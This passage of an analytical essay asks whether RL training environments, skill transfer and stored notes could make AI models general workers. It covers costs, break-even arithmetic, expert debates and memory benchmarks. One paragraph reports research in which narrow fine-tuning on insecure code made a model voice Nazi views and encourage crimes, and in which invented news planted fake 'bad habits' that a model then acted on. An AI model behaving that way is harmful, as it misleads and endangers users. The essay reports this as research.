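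Still, a lawsuit contains a lot of work that developers can check and repeat, such as finding precedents and verifying citations. Training on these tasks could therefore cover much of a lawyer's work without simulating a verdict. Whether the model would also be good at winning cases depends on how well the skills it learned transfer.

### Who sells the practice material, and for how much

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 young companies that sell environments. Some build copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. Mercor, Surge and Handshake supply experts such as accountants, doctors and lawyers, who write tasks for their own fields, along with expected solutions and rubrics. Laboratories also build environments themselves, which saves the supplier's margin and keeps their priorities secret. Laboratories are no longer the only customers.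 In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says its customers also include companies that build products on top of models, such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

Most prices come from interviews or from analysts, because the contracts are private:

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
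| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Supplier's contract with a laboratory | often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |

A laboratory that wants to keep an environment from its competitors pays four to five times as much. Practice also uses computing power. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if a laboratory uses the task in five training runs. They conclude that paying only $100 for the task itself would waste that computing. They work for Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, and they price tokens at what customers pay, which probably exceeds a laboratory's own cost. But their basic point, that a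 poor task wastes the computing spent on it, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Estimates of total spending are unconfirmed and vary widely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth expected into 2026. Both figures may be right, since the first was for a plan and the second covers only two fields. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does and has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, these would cost about $2 million to $20 million. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI was likely to spend about $19 billion on computing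 for research and development in 2026, so even the $1 billion reported for Anthropic would be small by comparison.

### When an environment pays for itself

Suppose an environment costs F to build, and the model trained in it saves d each time someone uses it for the work it learned there. Here d is the cost of having a person do the work, minus the cost of running the model and checking its output. The savings cover the cost of building the environment after F ÷ d uses.

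A copy of a complex application for $300,000 and 200 practice tasks at $1,000 each cost $500,000 in total, before any computing. If the model saves $20 per use, it breaks even after 25,000 uses. Common work can reach that number quickly. If 100,000 firms use the model to reconcile their bank accounts once a month, they will pass it in about a week.

A task that comes up only 500 times a year in the whole economy would take fifty years to pay back the same investment. Some rare tasks are still worth training a model to do because each instance is expensive. If the model saved $5,000 each time, 100 uses would recover the investment.

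The cost of training is usually hardest to recover for work specific to one firm. A podcast host who publishes fifty episodes a year would need 500 years to recover the cost of an environment for his editing preferences. Recovering the cost of even one $2,000 practice task would take him two years, and he might well change the format before then.

The saving per use is also easy to overestimate. Poeltl and colleagues spent over $57,000 running their agents on about 2,000 attempts, or roughly $28 each. A skilled person's time on the same tasks would cost far more, and the hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. But the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 16% of the tasks. Someone would have to find and repair the failures, which could use up much of the saving. Unlike the cost of training, the running cost per use doesn't shrink as more people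 use the model, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of any given level of ability falls fast.

Fixed costs of this kind have limited automation before. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products for damage. For each task, it compared the estimated cost of adapting an existing computer vision model with what firms pay people to do the work.

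The study's simplest example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6% of the job, so automating it would save around $14,000 a year. A production system would cost $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, not counting data and computing. Over the five-year life the study assumes, more than forty such bakeries would have to share the system to cover those two costs.

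Svanberg and colleagues found that firms building their own systems could profitably automate only 23% of visual work, measured by pay. If a single system did each task for the whole country, the figure would be 88%. Making the technology cheaper helped less than sharing it, because even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, firms building their own systems reached only 49%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues from the same group, also counts partial automation. It found that the share rises from 10.8% when each firm builds its own system to 96.7% when whole industry groups share one.

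These calculations estimate what would be profitable, not what firms did. The engineering cost comes from a single project that wasn't about vision, but varying it from a fifth of that amount to double never raised the 23% above 33%.

A general language model resembles the shared national system in these calculations. A laboratory pays for a spreadsheet environment once and can then sell the skill to all its customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected shared systems to spread slowly, partly because persuading many separate firms to adopt each one is expensive. A firm that already subscribes to a general model gets the model's new skills without having to be persuaded again.

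This makes broad coverage look affordable. The US Department of Labor's database of occupations lists 18,796 tasks, by Li and colleagues' count. Building one $500,000 environment for each would cost $9.4 billion, about half of OpenAI's projected research computing spending for 2026. The total could be lower because some tasks are manual work that a language model couldn't do, or higher because many are broad enough to need several environments. Building an environment also doesn't guarantee that a model will master the task. Still, cost alone seems unlikely to prevent task-level generality in work that developers can check and repeat.

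Job-level generality is harder to achieve this way, because whole jobs include local work with too few uses to justify building a training environment. One manufacturer in Svanberg and colleagues' case studies wanted a system that could identify the company's parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The researchers doubted that the supplier of a general model would ever have the data to label one firm's products, let alone every firm's, and expected such specialised knowledge to require further training.

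With general models, firms can now put local knowledge in the model's input, which is cheaper than training the model on it. Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a file of house standards, written like a firm's internal guidelines. This reduces the fixed cost of adapting the model from that of a training project to that of writing a document. However, the agents often applied formatting conventions inconsistently, and such a file can hold only what somebody has thought to write down.

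## Do separately trained skills add up to a general worker?

A frozen model has to rely on its training for anything that nobody has written down, and most of that training was for other work. How much of a job it can do then depends on how much of the job its developers trained it for, and on how well its skills transfer to the rest. People who think narrow automation can produce a general worker expect training to cover much of the job, skills to transfer well, or both. Sceptics think the part not covered by training is large and differs from one employer to the next.

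### Services that build other services

The idea that many narrow abilities could amount to a general one predates ChatGPT. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a range of services instead of a single artificial mind. One system might translate documents while another designs machine parts. The range can keep growing because one of the services builds new systems for work that no existing system can do. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI could automate more and more of this development. The services could eventually cover nearly everything without including any system that resembles a general employee.

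Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from competence. With AI, the learning can take place in a laboratory, while the model that does the work learns nothing on the job. We tend to assume that a competent worker is also a good learner because a human worker, such as an accountant, learns and works with the same brain. Drexler also sees advantages in learning centrally, as with self-driving vehicles. When an unusual junction confuses one car, its maker can train the whole fleet on the problem, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes.

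Such a system would have difficulty serving the podcast host. If automated development cut the price of a training environment for his editing preferences from $500,000 to $500, he would recover the money in six months instead of 500 years. But the development service could learn from his reactions to only fifty episodes a year, and current training methods usually need far more practice than that. Learning from other customers as well wouldn't help much, because they have different shows.

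A reader's comment under Patel's December 2025 essay answers this kind of objection well. The commenter suggests comparing a human worker with an organisation of AI agents instead of a single agent. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience at once, work out which missing skills were holding customers back, build training environments for those skills and update the model. Even if the organisation needed a thousand times as much data as a person, it might learn a new job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The same exception seems to apply to this host's show, since there is only one of it.

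If this system worked and the model kept its earlier abilities, though, it would be continual learning even in the strict sense. The commenter calls it a sort of continual learning mechanism. Drexler's model is therefore more convincing as a route to task-level generality, because developers could build services for well-specified tasks without using any customer's experience. To cover whole jobs, Drexler's model seems to need a slow, collective kind of continual learning.

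### Enough of the right data

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that current algorithms would be enough to automate white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stopped, provided developers had enough of the right kinds of data. Trenton Bricken, who gave his five-year estimate in the same interview, thought this would be worth doing even if developers had to teach the model every task individually.

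They are probably right about the cost. *You Better Mechanize*, a post about the environment company Mechanize, quotes the company's figure of around $18 trillion a year for the total pay of American workers. An environment for every listed task might cost $9.4 billion, about 0.05% of that. Douglas has a financial interest in this argument because the post lists him as an investor in Mechanize, but it lists Patel as one too.

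Getting the right kinds of data is harder. Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of every screen in America, which would show what people did but often not why. A recording of the editor's screen shows that she kept a joke but may not show why. Douglas also said models do well when a task has a good feedback loop and struggle when it is poorly defined or requires a lot of discovery. In 2025 he thought reinforcement learning had conclusively brought models to expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics.

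He was optimistic that longer tasks would sometimes be easier to judge. An agent either made money on the internet or it didn't, even if nobody can grade each step. But some results take time no matter how much computing power a laboratory has. Douglas noted, for example, that progress in biology will depend partly on how fast cells grow.

Patel objected that people learn a job by doing it, while models seem to need a custom environment for every skill. Bricken replied that we forget how much people need to be shown. Someone who had never used Photoshop would probably go online and watch a demonstration before editing a photo. That's fair, but a person may need only one demonstration. Douglas conceded there was no evidence that models could learn as fast as people.

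Bricken thought size might explain some of the difference. He compared a model with two trillion weights to the human brain, which has an estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses, and pointed out that larger models learn from fewer examples. He didn't claim to know how to convert synapses into weights. If he is right, spoon-feeding should take less work as models grow, even if they learn nothing after release.

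Neither man argued against continual learning. Douglas said he would prefer models to learn on the job and expected this to start happening within a year or two, but his claim is about what would still be possible if it didn't.

### Specialists that have to learn

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue for specialised AI on different grounds. They don't think people are general in any meaningful way. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs play far better. We consider him good at chess because we compare him with other people, who are bad at it. On this view, people are specialists who adapt very well within the range of problems evolution prepared them for, and they are extremely useful anyway, so AI doesn't have to be general to be useful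 either.

The "no free lunch" theorem, on which part of the argument rests, is only weak evidence against a general worker. It shows that no single learning method works best across all possible problems, including endless meaningless ones, whereas paid jobs have a lot in common. An accountant and a lawyer, for example, both read documents, check details and explain the results to clients.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system with limited resources can do better on a few tasks if it doesn't have to use them on many others. KAT-Coder's developers found a slight loss when they merged their experts into one model, which is consistent with this. But an employer might accept a slightly worse spreadsheet from a system that can also write the covering email.

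The group proposes aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is AI that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks rather than by what it can already do, because a list of tasks to test would never stop growing.

This definition gives some support to both sides. It allows useful AI to consist of specialists, as Drexler thought, but it measures progress by learning, as Patel would want. It also leaves open where the adaptation happens. A laboratory could produce a specialist for any new task within a day, which would be very fast narrow automation, or a released system could adapt to the task by itself and keep what it had learned, which would be continual learning in the broad sense.

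### Can a list of skills cover even one job?

In the December 2025 essay, Patel argued that building in a predefined set of skills could not automate even a single job. He wrote that every day a worker has to do a hundred things that require judgment, situational awareness, and skills and context learned on the job. These things differ between people, and from day to day for the same person.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who compares today's training to the era of expert systems, programs that followed rules written by experts. Laboratories now pay doctors and other specialists for worked examples instead of rules, and train models to imitate those examples. Millidge took the need for so much of this work as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have, and so expected AGI slightly later.

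The comparison is useful, but an expert system couldn't handle cases its rules didn't cover, while a trained network will often do something sensible in a case that is merely similar to its examples. Patel's conclusion has a related weakness, because a developer could train a skill in advance that is useful in many situations the developer never thought of. Asking a client what she disliked is one such skill. The editor also arrived with skills from earlier work that helped her learn the show. Patel is probably right that narrow skills can't cover a job, but he may be wrong if the trained skills are broad enough.

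Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, so a set of inefficiently learned skills doesn't qualify, however large it gets. The post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard estimates, deliberately generously, that a human professional has played for 23 years, which is less than 1/2,500 of that time. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the same few opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

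Slow learning matters less if training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions. Writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2026, Patel gave this argument as the optimists' answer to complaints like Bouchard's. It holds as long as the task changes more slowly than developers release new models. A model trained each winter can probably keep up with annual changes in tax rules, but it would have to adapt within the session to keep up with an opponent who changes tactics every evening. A language model can read a note about the new tactics, which AlphaStar couldn't, so the AlphaStar example is weaker evidence about language models than the enormous ratio suggests.

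Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion through a more theoretical argument. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes a talk in which Javed presented the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't represent the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions) or value function (the estimate of future reward from each situation). It has to approximate, and it does best to spend its limited capacity on the part of the world it is in now. When it moves on or its surroundings change, its approximations have to change too. According to Sequoia Capital, this is why Sutton and Javed think agents must keep updating, and why they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They don't believe any simulator could be complex enough.

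If the hypothesis is right, no training programme will ever cover everything in advance. But employers don't need optimal behaviour, and they manage with human workers, whose brains are also far smaller than the world. An editor copes by knowing a lot about one show and looking up the rest. A frozen model could do something similar by reading a file about the show at the start of each session. The hypothesis is therefore a good argument for continual learning in the broad sense, because somebody or something has to keep the file up to date, but it doesn't establish that the changes have to go into the model's weights.

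### A hundred tasks a day

Patel's hundred things a day allow a rough calculation of how much harder a job is than its tasks. Suppose an AI does each task correctly 99% of the time and its failures are independent. The chance of a day without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. The table extends this to higher reliability, with 250 working days in a year:

| Success on each task | Chance of a day without failure | Expected failures per year |
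|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 250 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 25 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2.5 |

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar point about money. If a company uses a model to summarise financial documents, somebody has to check the summaries, and any missed errors may lead to more expensive ones later. The post suggests that the model may need to be 99.999% reliable, if people are. That may well be true of driving, but people are probably much less reliable in most office work, where an editor who made only 25 mistakes in a year would be remarkable.

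The failures are also unlikely to be independent. If a model misunderstands the host's new format, it may fail every task that depends on that format. In the extreme case, an AI with 99% reliability would work perfectly for 99 days and do everything wrong on the hundredth. It would have far more good days than the table suggests, but the bad day might be harder to repair. Some failures also hardly matter, and others get caught. A check that caught nine in ten failures would raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%, though running it would take extra work. An employer mainly cares how much the uncaught failures cost.

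Suppose AI can take over only some of a job's tasks, which make up a share *s* of working time. If the AI does them instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, a day's work takes 1 − *s* of a day. Output per person can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the job at best doubles output, and automating 90% at best multiplies it by ten.

*You Better Mechanize* warns that automating 50% or even 90% of a job leaves much of the value unrealized, because the human becomes the bottleneck. Automating 90% could still raise a person's output tenfold, which would be enormous, but checking the AI's work can use up much of that gain. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work did, the person spends 10% of the old time on the remaining tasks and 18% on checking, so output rises only to about 3.6 times its old level.

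The limit assumes that a job's tasks stay the same, but firms have good reason to change them. The same post describes a hypothetical company that replaces some job titles with AI, then hires people to divide the remaining work into pieces that suit AI better. Some of the remaining human tasks might be unnecessary, or might exist only because people did the other tasks.

Splitting up a job can also make the human part harder. The editor learns which tangents to keep partly by listening to hours of raw recordings. If the AI makes all the first cuts, she saves most of her week, but after a year she may be worse at the judgments the host still pays her for.

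An AI that did 90% of the work in every office job would do most paid cognitive work, measured in hours, and this could happen before continual learning in either sense. But it might not be able to hold any of those jobs. Job-level generality would also require doing the remaining 10%, the part for which developers are least likely to have built a training environment.

### How far practice carries over

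Laboratories are counting on transfer to fill that gap. In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel describes their bet that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach them general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. He sets a very high standard for success. The model would have to be able to advise Lyndon Johnson on winning a Texas Senate seat in 1948 better than Johnson could have advised himself, and to build SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002. Most paid cognitive work doesn't require such abilities, so useful general AI needs much less transfer. Patel calls the extent of transfer from RLVR an open empirical question.

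In a controlled test, researchers would measure one model's performance in some domains, train it with RLVR only in others, and then repeat the measurements with the same harness. The change in its scores is the forward transfer from the forgetting matrix. Comparing a new commercial model with its predecessor can't replace this test, because outsiders rarely know which domains the developer trained on.

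Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment comes fairly close, but only within one field, so it leaves open whether their model also got better at reading contracts. The specialists that laboratories merge into general models are uneven, which suggests that training in one field transfers only partly to others. Even so, a mathematics specialist can be much worse at programming than the programming specialist and still be better at it than before its mathematics training.

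Training on one skill may help with others by teaching good habits. In the interview with Patel, Douglas discussed the finding that models can improve a lot after training on a single example. He thought the example taught them to backtrack when an approach fails and to format the answer correctly, which would help on many kinds of problem. But a model needs to learn such habits only once, so a quick early gain doesn't show that training in the thousandth environment will help outside that environment's field.

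Patel brought up a Tsinghua University study, which found that an ordinary pretrained model could answer as many questions as its reasoning-trained version if it had enough tries. The training had mainly made the right answers more likely. Douglas objected that the study used open models that had probably had little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned to play better than any person from rewards alone. If the Tsinghua result holds more widely, RLVR can't take a model far beyond what pretraining made possible. It could still make the model much more reliable, which would be very useful in a model that does a hundred tasks a day.

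Research on models' internal activity suggests that they represent some concepts generally, which is encouraging for transfer because a skill attached to a general concept could apply wherever the concept does. Bricken described work at Anthropic that used only text to find a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a colleague showed the model a photograph of the bridge, the same pattern became active. Models also share patterns across languages for ideas such as "large" and "hot", and larger models share more of them. But these findings don't show that a model trained to find errors in accounts can find them in a legal brief.

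Some of the most striking transfer Bricken described was unwelcome. Researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on code with security flaws, and it began to express Nazi views and encourage crimes. His colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented news articles saying that AI models have 52 bad habits. If someone then made up a new habit, such as a love of giving financial advice, and told the model it was a research finding, the model would sometimes start giving financial advice when asked about volcanoes.

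So narrow training can affect behaviour a long way from the training material. In both cases, though, something like character spread. A little training can make a model careless at everything, but general competence takes longer to train because work such as law or accounting also requires a lot of specific knowledge.

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that training builds what psychologists call crystallized intelligence (acquired skills and knowledge) much better than fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Its writer once thought that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean AGI, but models turned out to do very well on the SAT while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. The post acknowledges that the evidence is unclear, since models show both general reasoning skills and very uneven performance.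 If the post is right, broad coverage could still produce task-level generality, but job-level generality would be much harder to achieve.

Even weak transfer could matter if it accumulates. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of attempts in a field where it has not been trained, direct training would raise this to 90%, and training in each environment from a neighbouring field closes 5% of the remaining gap. After twenty such environments, 36% of the gap is left, and the model succeeds about 72% of the time without any direct training. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model learns something new from each environment. If it mainly learns to check its work in all twenty, the gains will stop after the first few.

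It is unclear whether spending more on RLVR would help. In a December 2025 essay, Patel complains that RLVR has no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take something like a million times more reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because Ord based it on a few published charts for OpenAI's reasoning models. It also assumes more of the same sort of training, so it doesn't cover what happens when developers add new domains.

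### From short tasks to long ones

A job also lasts much longer than most training tasks, so skills have to transfer from short work to long work. Better reliability alone can account for part of this transfer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a five-step task 77% of the time and a fifty-step task only 8% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99% per step brings these figures to 95% and 61%. Practice on short tasks could therefore greatly improve performance on long ones, if the long task consists of the same kinds of steps and one mistake ruins it.

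Patel suspects that this transfer is limited, citing a remark by Dario Amodei. Asked why models get worse when their context windows fill up, Amodei said that a developer might train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones, and "maybe you get these degradations". Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. If it doesn't, he asks, how could training on many office tasks prepare a model to build a business from scratch?

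Patel says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Context length is the amount of text a model processes at once, not the length of a task. Finding one date in a 500-page contract is a short task with a long context. An agent can also work for a week with a fairly short context if it saves notes and clears the rest. A model might handle very long inputs badly for technical reasons and still be good at planning.

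Models can complete increasingly long tasks, but this doesn't show whether their skills transfer either. Patel agrees that models are solving more ambitious problems over longer periods, and regular users of coding agents have noticed it too. However, Douglas said in 2025 that developers would greatly lengthen their training tasks over the following year or two. The improvement could therefore come from transfer, from direct practice on longer tasks, or from both. Only a test that kept the training tasks short could separate the two causes.

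Skills might not have to transfer very far from training before continual learning can take over. Patel expects RLVR to produce an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar setting, try different strategies and recover from mistakes. Such an agent would be competent enough to start real work and could then learn from it, first in fields close to its training and later in more distant ones. A frozen model doesn't get this second stage of learning, so it needs more from its training. It has to start with skills good enough for the whole job, or be able to work out what it is missing during the job.

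Transfer can't supply some of the knowledge the model lacks, such as this host's dislike of cold opens. At most, training could teach the model to ask him, look through his old corrections and act on what it found.

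## Can context and stored notes replace learning in the weights?

A frozen model can use the host's old corrections only if the harness saves them and puts them back into the context window. If this works well enough, an AI could do a whole job for months, not just single tasks, even before continual learning in the strict sense exists.

### How a frozen model uses its past

Text in the context window affects a model through its key-value cache. For each token it reads, the model computes and stores a set of numbers at every layer. When it produces the next token, it compares its current state with the stored numbers and draws most on the passages that match best. The weights don't change, but the result depends on what is in the cache. This is how one paragraph that Patel rewrote could improve the model's next suggestions.

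The cache normally disappears with the session, and in long work the window may fill up before then. The harness has to carry something forward, usually text. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared several ways of doing this:

- The simplest is to keep the whole history in the window for as long as it fits.
- A notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it works and reads again at the next step.
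- Mem0, a retrieval system, extracts separate memories and fetches the ten most relevant ones.
- ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each finished task.

They also tested two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When a conversation grows too long, these agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel complained that Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had run into the same problem, suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do, so that the model would read it whenever it was about to change that line. He hadn't tried this, but it seems sensible if you can tell in advance which reasons will matter.

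### One lesson, from failure to reuse

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested stored lessons in a simulated bank. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. Their agent talked to a customer played by another model and could search about 700 policy documents. It succeeded at a task if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times.

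Suppose a customer who travels a lot asks for the card with the highest cash back and no annual fee. The agent recommends a travel card and files the application, but the bank's rules favour an everyday card for this customer, so the agent fails the task. The customer and cards are invented, but the procedure is from the study.

After the conversation, the agent receives the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with what it did. It then has to write one rule in a fixed form, such as "WHEN a frequent traveller wants the highest cash back and refuses any annual fee, THEN apply for the Everyday card." It files the rule under a question that a future agent might ask. A program rejects the rule if it lacks a crucial detail, such as the exact name of the card.

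On the next attempt, the agent's context window contains nothing from the first. The customer's opening message comes with a reminder to search its memory before answering. The agent finds the rule and must either follow it or explain why it doesn't apply. This time, the agent applies for the right card. It then rates the rule as correct, which helps the rule rank higher in later searches.

With Mistral Large as its model, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory and 17.0% with lessons from corrections. When it was told only whether it had succeeded and had to work out the lesson itself, it reached 10.3%. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The runs without memory serve as a reset control, so most of the improvement must come from the stored lessons, although there was only one run of each condition.

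The conditions were favourable, because the feedback was always accurate and the same 97 tasks kept coming back. The simulated customers did phrase things differently each time, so the agent had to recognise a situation and couldn't just repeat an answer. But the lessons hardly helped with new tasks. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round it could draw on lessons from dozens of other tasks. Even so, it did about as well in that round as it did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own decisive rule. They may be right, but the result still shows only that notes help with situations the agent has met before. That would be valuable in a call centre, but less so for a podcast editor, who never gets the same episode twice.

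Storing the right rule also didn't guarantee success. After Mistral Large passed a task with the help of corrections, it passed the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Without memory, the rate was 61%, because some tasks were easy enough to pass repeatedly anyway.

### Why notes might be enough

Mowshowitz replies that the hundred or so hours Patel spent on his podcast tools are very little compared with the work somebody could put into them. He argues that if a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style within a session, Patel could save a set of good examples and start every session with them. A model can also write its own tools, or divide a job among several copies that each receive different background material. Mowshowitz guesses that about ten such tricks together would solve most of the problem.

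He also points out how much people spend on training one another. An American doctor goes through college, medical school and a residency, and many other employees cost their firms money for years before they become profitable. Few firms make a comparable effort to teach an AI one job, which is reasonable while better models keep appearing. The effort would be more worthwhile if progress slowed.

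This is a good reply to anyone who has tried a few prompts and given up. But Mowshowitz imagines a team working on the problem, and a podcast host doesn't have one. If people have to choose the examples and design the workflow for every employer, they are doing much of the learning for the AI, and the cost may wipe out the savings. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger if a company can build one harness that does this work for all its customers.

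Unlike changes to the weights, notes can also be shared between different models. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the lessons that Sonnet 5 had collected, its success rate rose to 28.9%, higher than both its rate with its own lessons and Sonnet's rate with none. Sonnet also improved, to 31.4%, when given Mistral's lessons. A firm could therefore share one agent's experience with all its others, even if they run on models from different developers. It could also correct a bad lesson by editing a sentence.

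Ryan Greenblatt defended frozen models differently, arguing in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes that for most useful tasks, something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding AI back. In 2025, for example, models working alone on software did worse than a person with three hours. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so the models' main weakness there must have been something else. This comparison is little evidence about the fourth month of a job, though. Greenblatt accepted that learning might well be the limiting factor in Patel's podcast tasks, and he suggested some further training, which would change the model's weights.

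### The saxophone

Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asks us to imagine instead that each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that no student will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

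Mowshowitz isn't so sure, because the instructions could run to millions of tokens and the teacher could send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. He is also confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He concedes that the language model couldn't do this by itself, so the robot example doesn't fully answer Patel's argument. But it does show that stored knowledge can be more than a description. An agent that has worked out how to even out the sound levels in the host's recordings, for instance, can save the method as a program and run it every week.

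The analogy is also about a beginner, whereas a released model is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band. If she reads that the band plays a certain song slowly and leaves the last chorus to the drummer, she can do that the same evening because she already knows how to play. Much of what the podcast editor learns is similar. For example, a model that can already edit can start leaving out cold opens after reading one sentence saying that the host dislikes them.

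Other parts of the job are closer to learning the instrument. After six months, the editor may hear in a guest's voice that a rambling answer is about to become interesting, without being able to explain how she knows. A written rule would help little here. Fifty examples of answers she kept or cut might convey some of this skill, since a model can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, but how much it would pick up would have to be tested. Patel's objection is therefore strongest where a job requires an ability that the model's training didn't provide and that the people who have it can't describe.

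### What it costs to keep everything

Patel's other objection is that context takes a lot of memory to store. His example is Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token the model reads, while its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text.

Both figures are correct. The model has 80 layers. For each token, each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, the keys and the values, and every number takes two bytes:

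80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

The weights take 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the ratio is roughly 35 million to one.

However, the ratio compares storage space, not knowledge gained. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each token. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold intermediate results that make the token easy to use later, and many of those bits are probably redundant. The figure for the weights is also hard to interpret, because if Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, the bits per token would have halved, although the model would probably have learned more.

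Storing the cache costs money. At this rate, a million tokens would need a cache of about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. All customers can share one set of weights, but each needs a separate cache. The same million tokens take up only a few megabytes as plain text, so the harness can save the text and have the model reread it when necessary. This uses computation instead of storage. Many newer models also need much less cache per token.

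Whether a whole history fits in the context window depends on the job. Six months of the podcast would be about 25 episodes. At 20,000 words per transcript, they would come to roughly 700,000 tokens, and the host's complaints would add very little, so all of it would fit in DeepSeek V4's million-token window. A coding agent that used 100,000 tokens per working day would fill the same window in two weeks. After that, a person or a program would have to decide what to keep.

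### Choosing what to keep

Asawa and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well current systems make that choice. Their benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting, and each has a hidden pattern that a system can learn only by doing the tasks. In one field, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

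With a reset control for every system, the benchmark reports the gain from memory as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. These are the average gains for three of the models:

| What the system keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
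|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| ACE's playbook | 8.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Coding agent with compaction | 14.6% (Codex) | 23.9% (Claude Code) | not tested |

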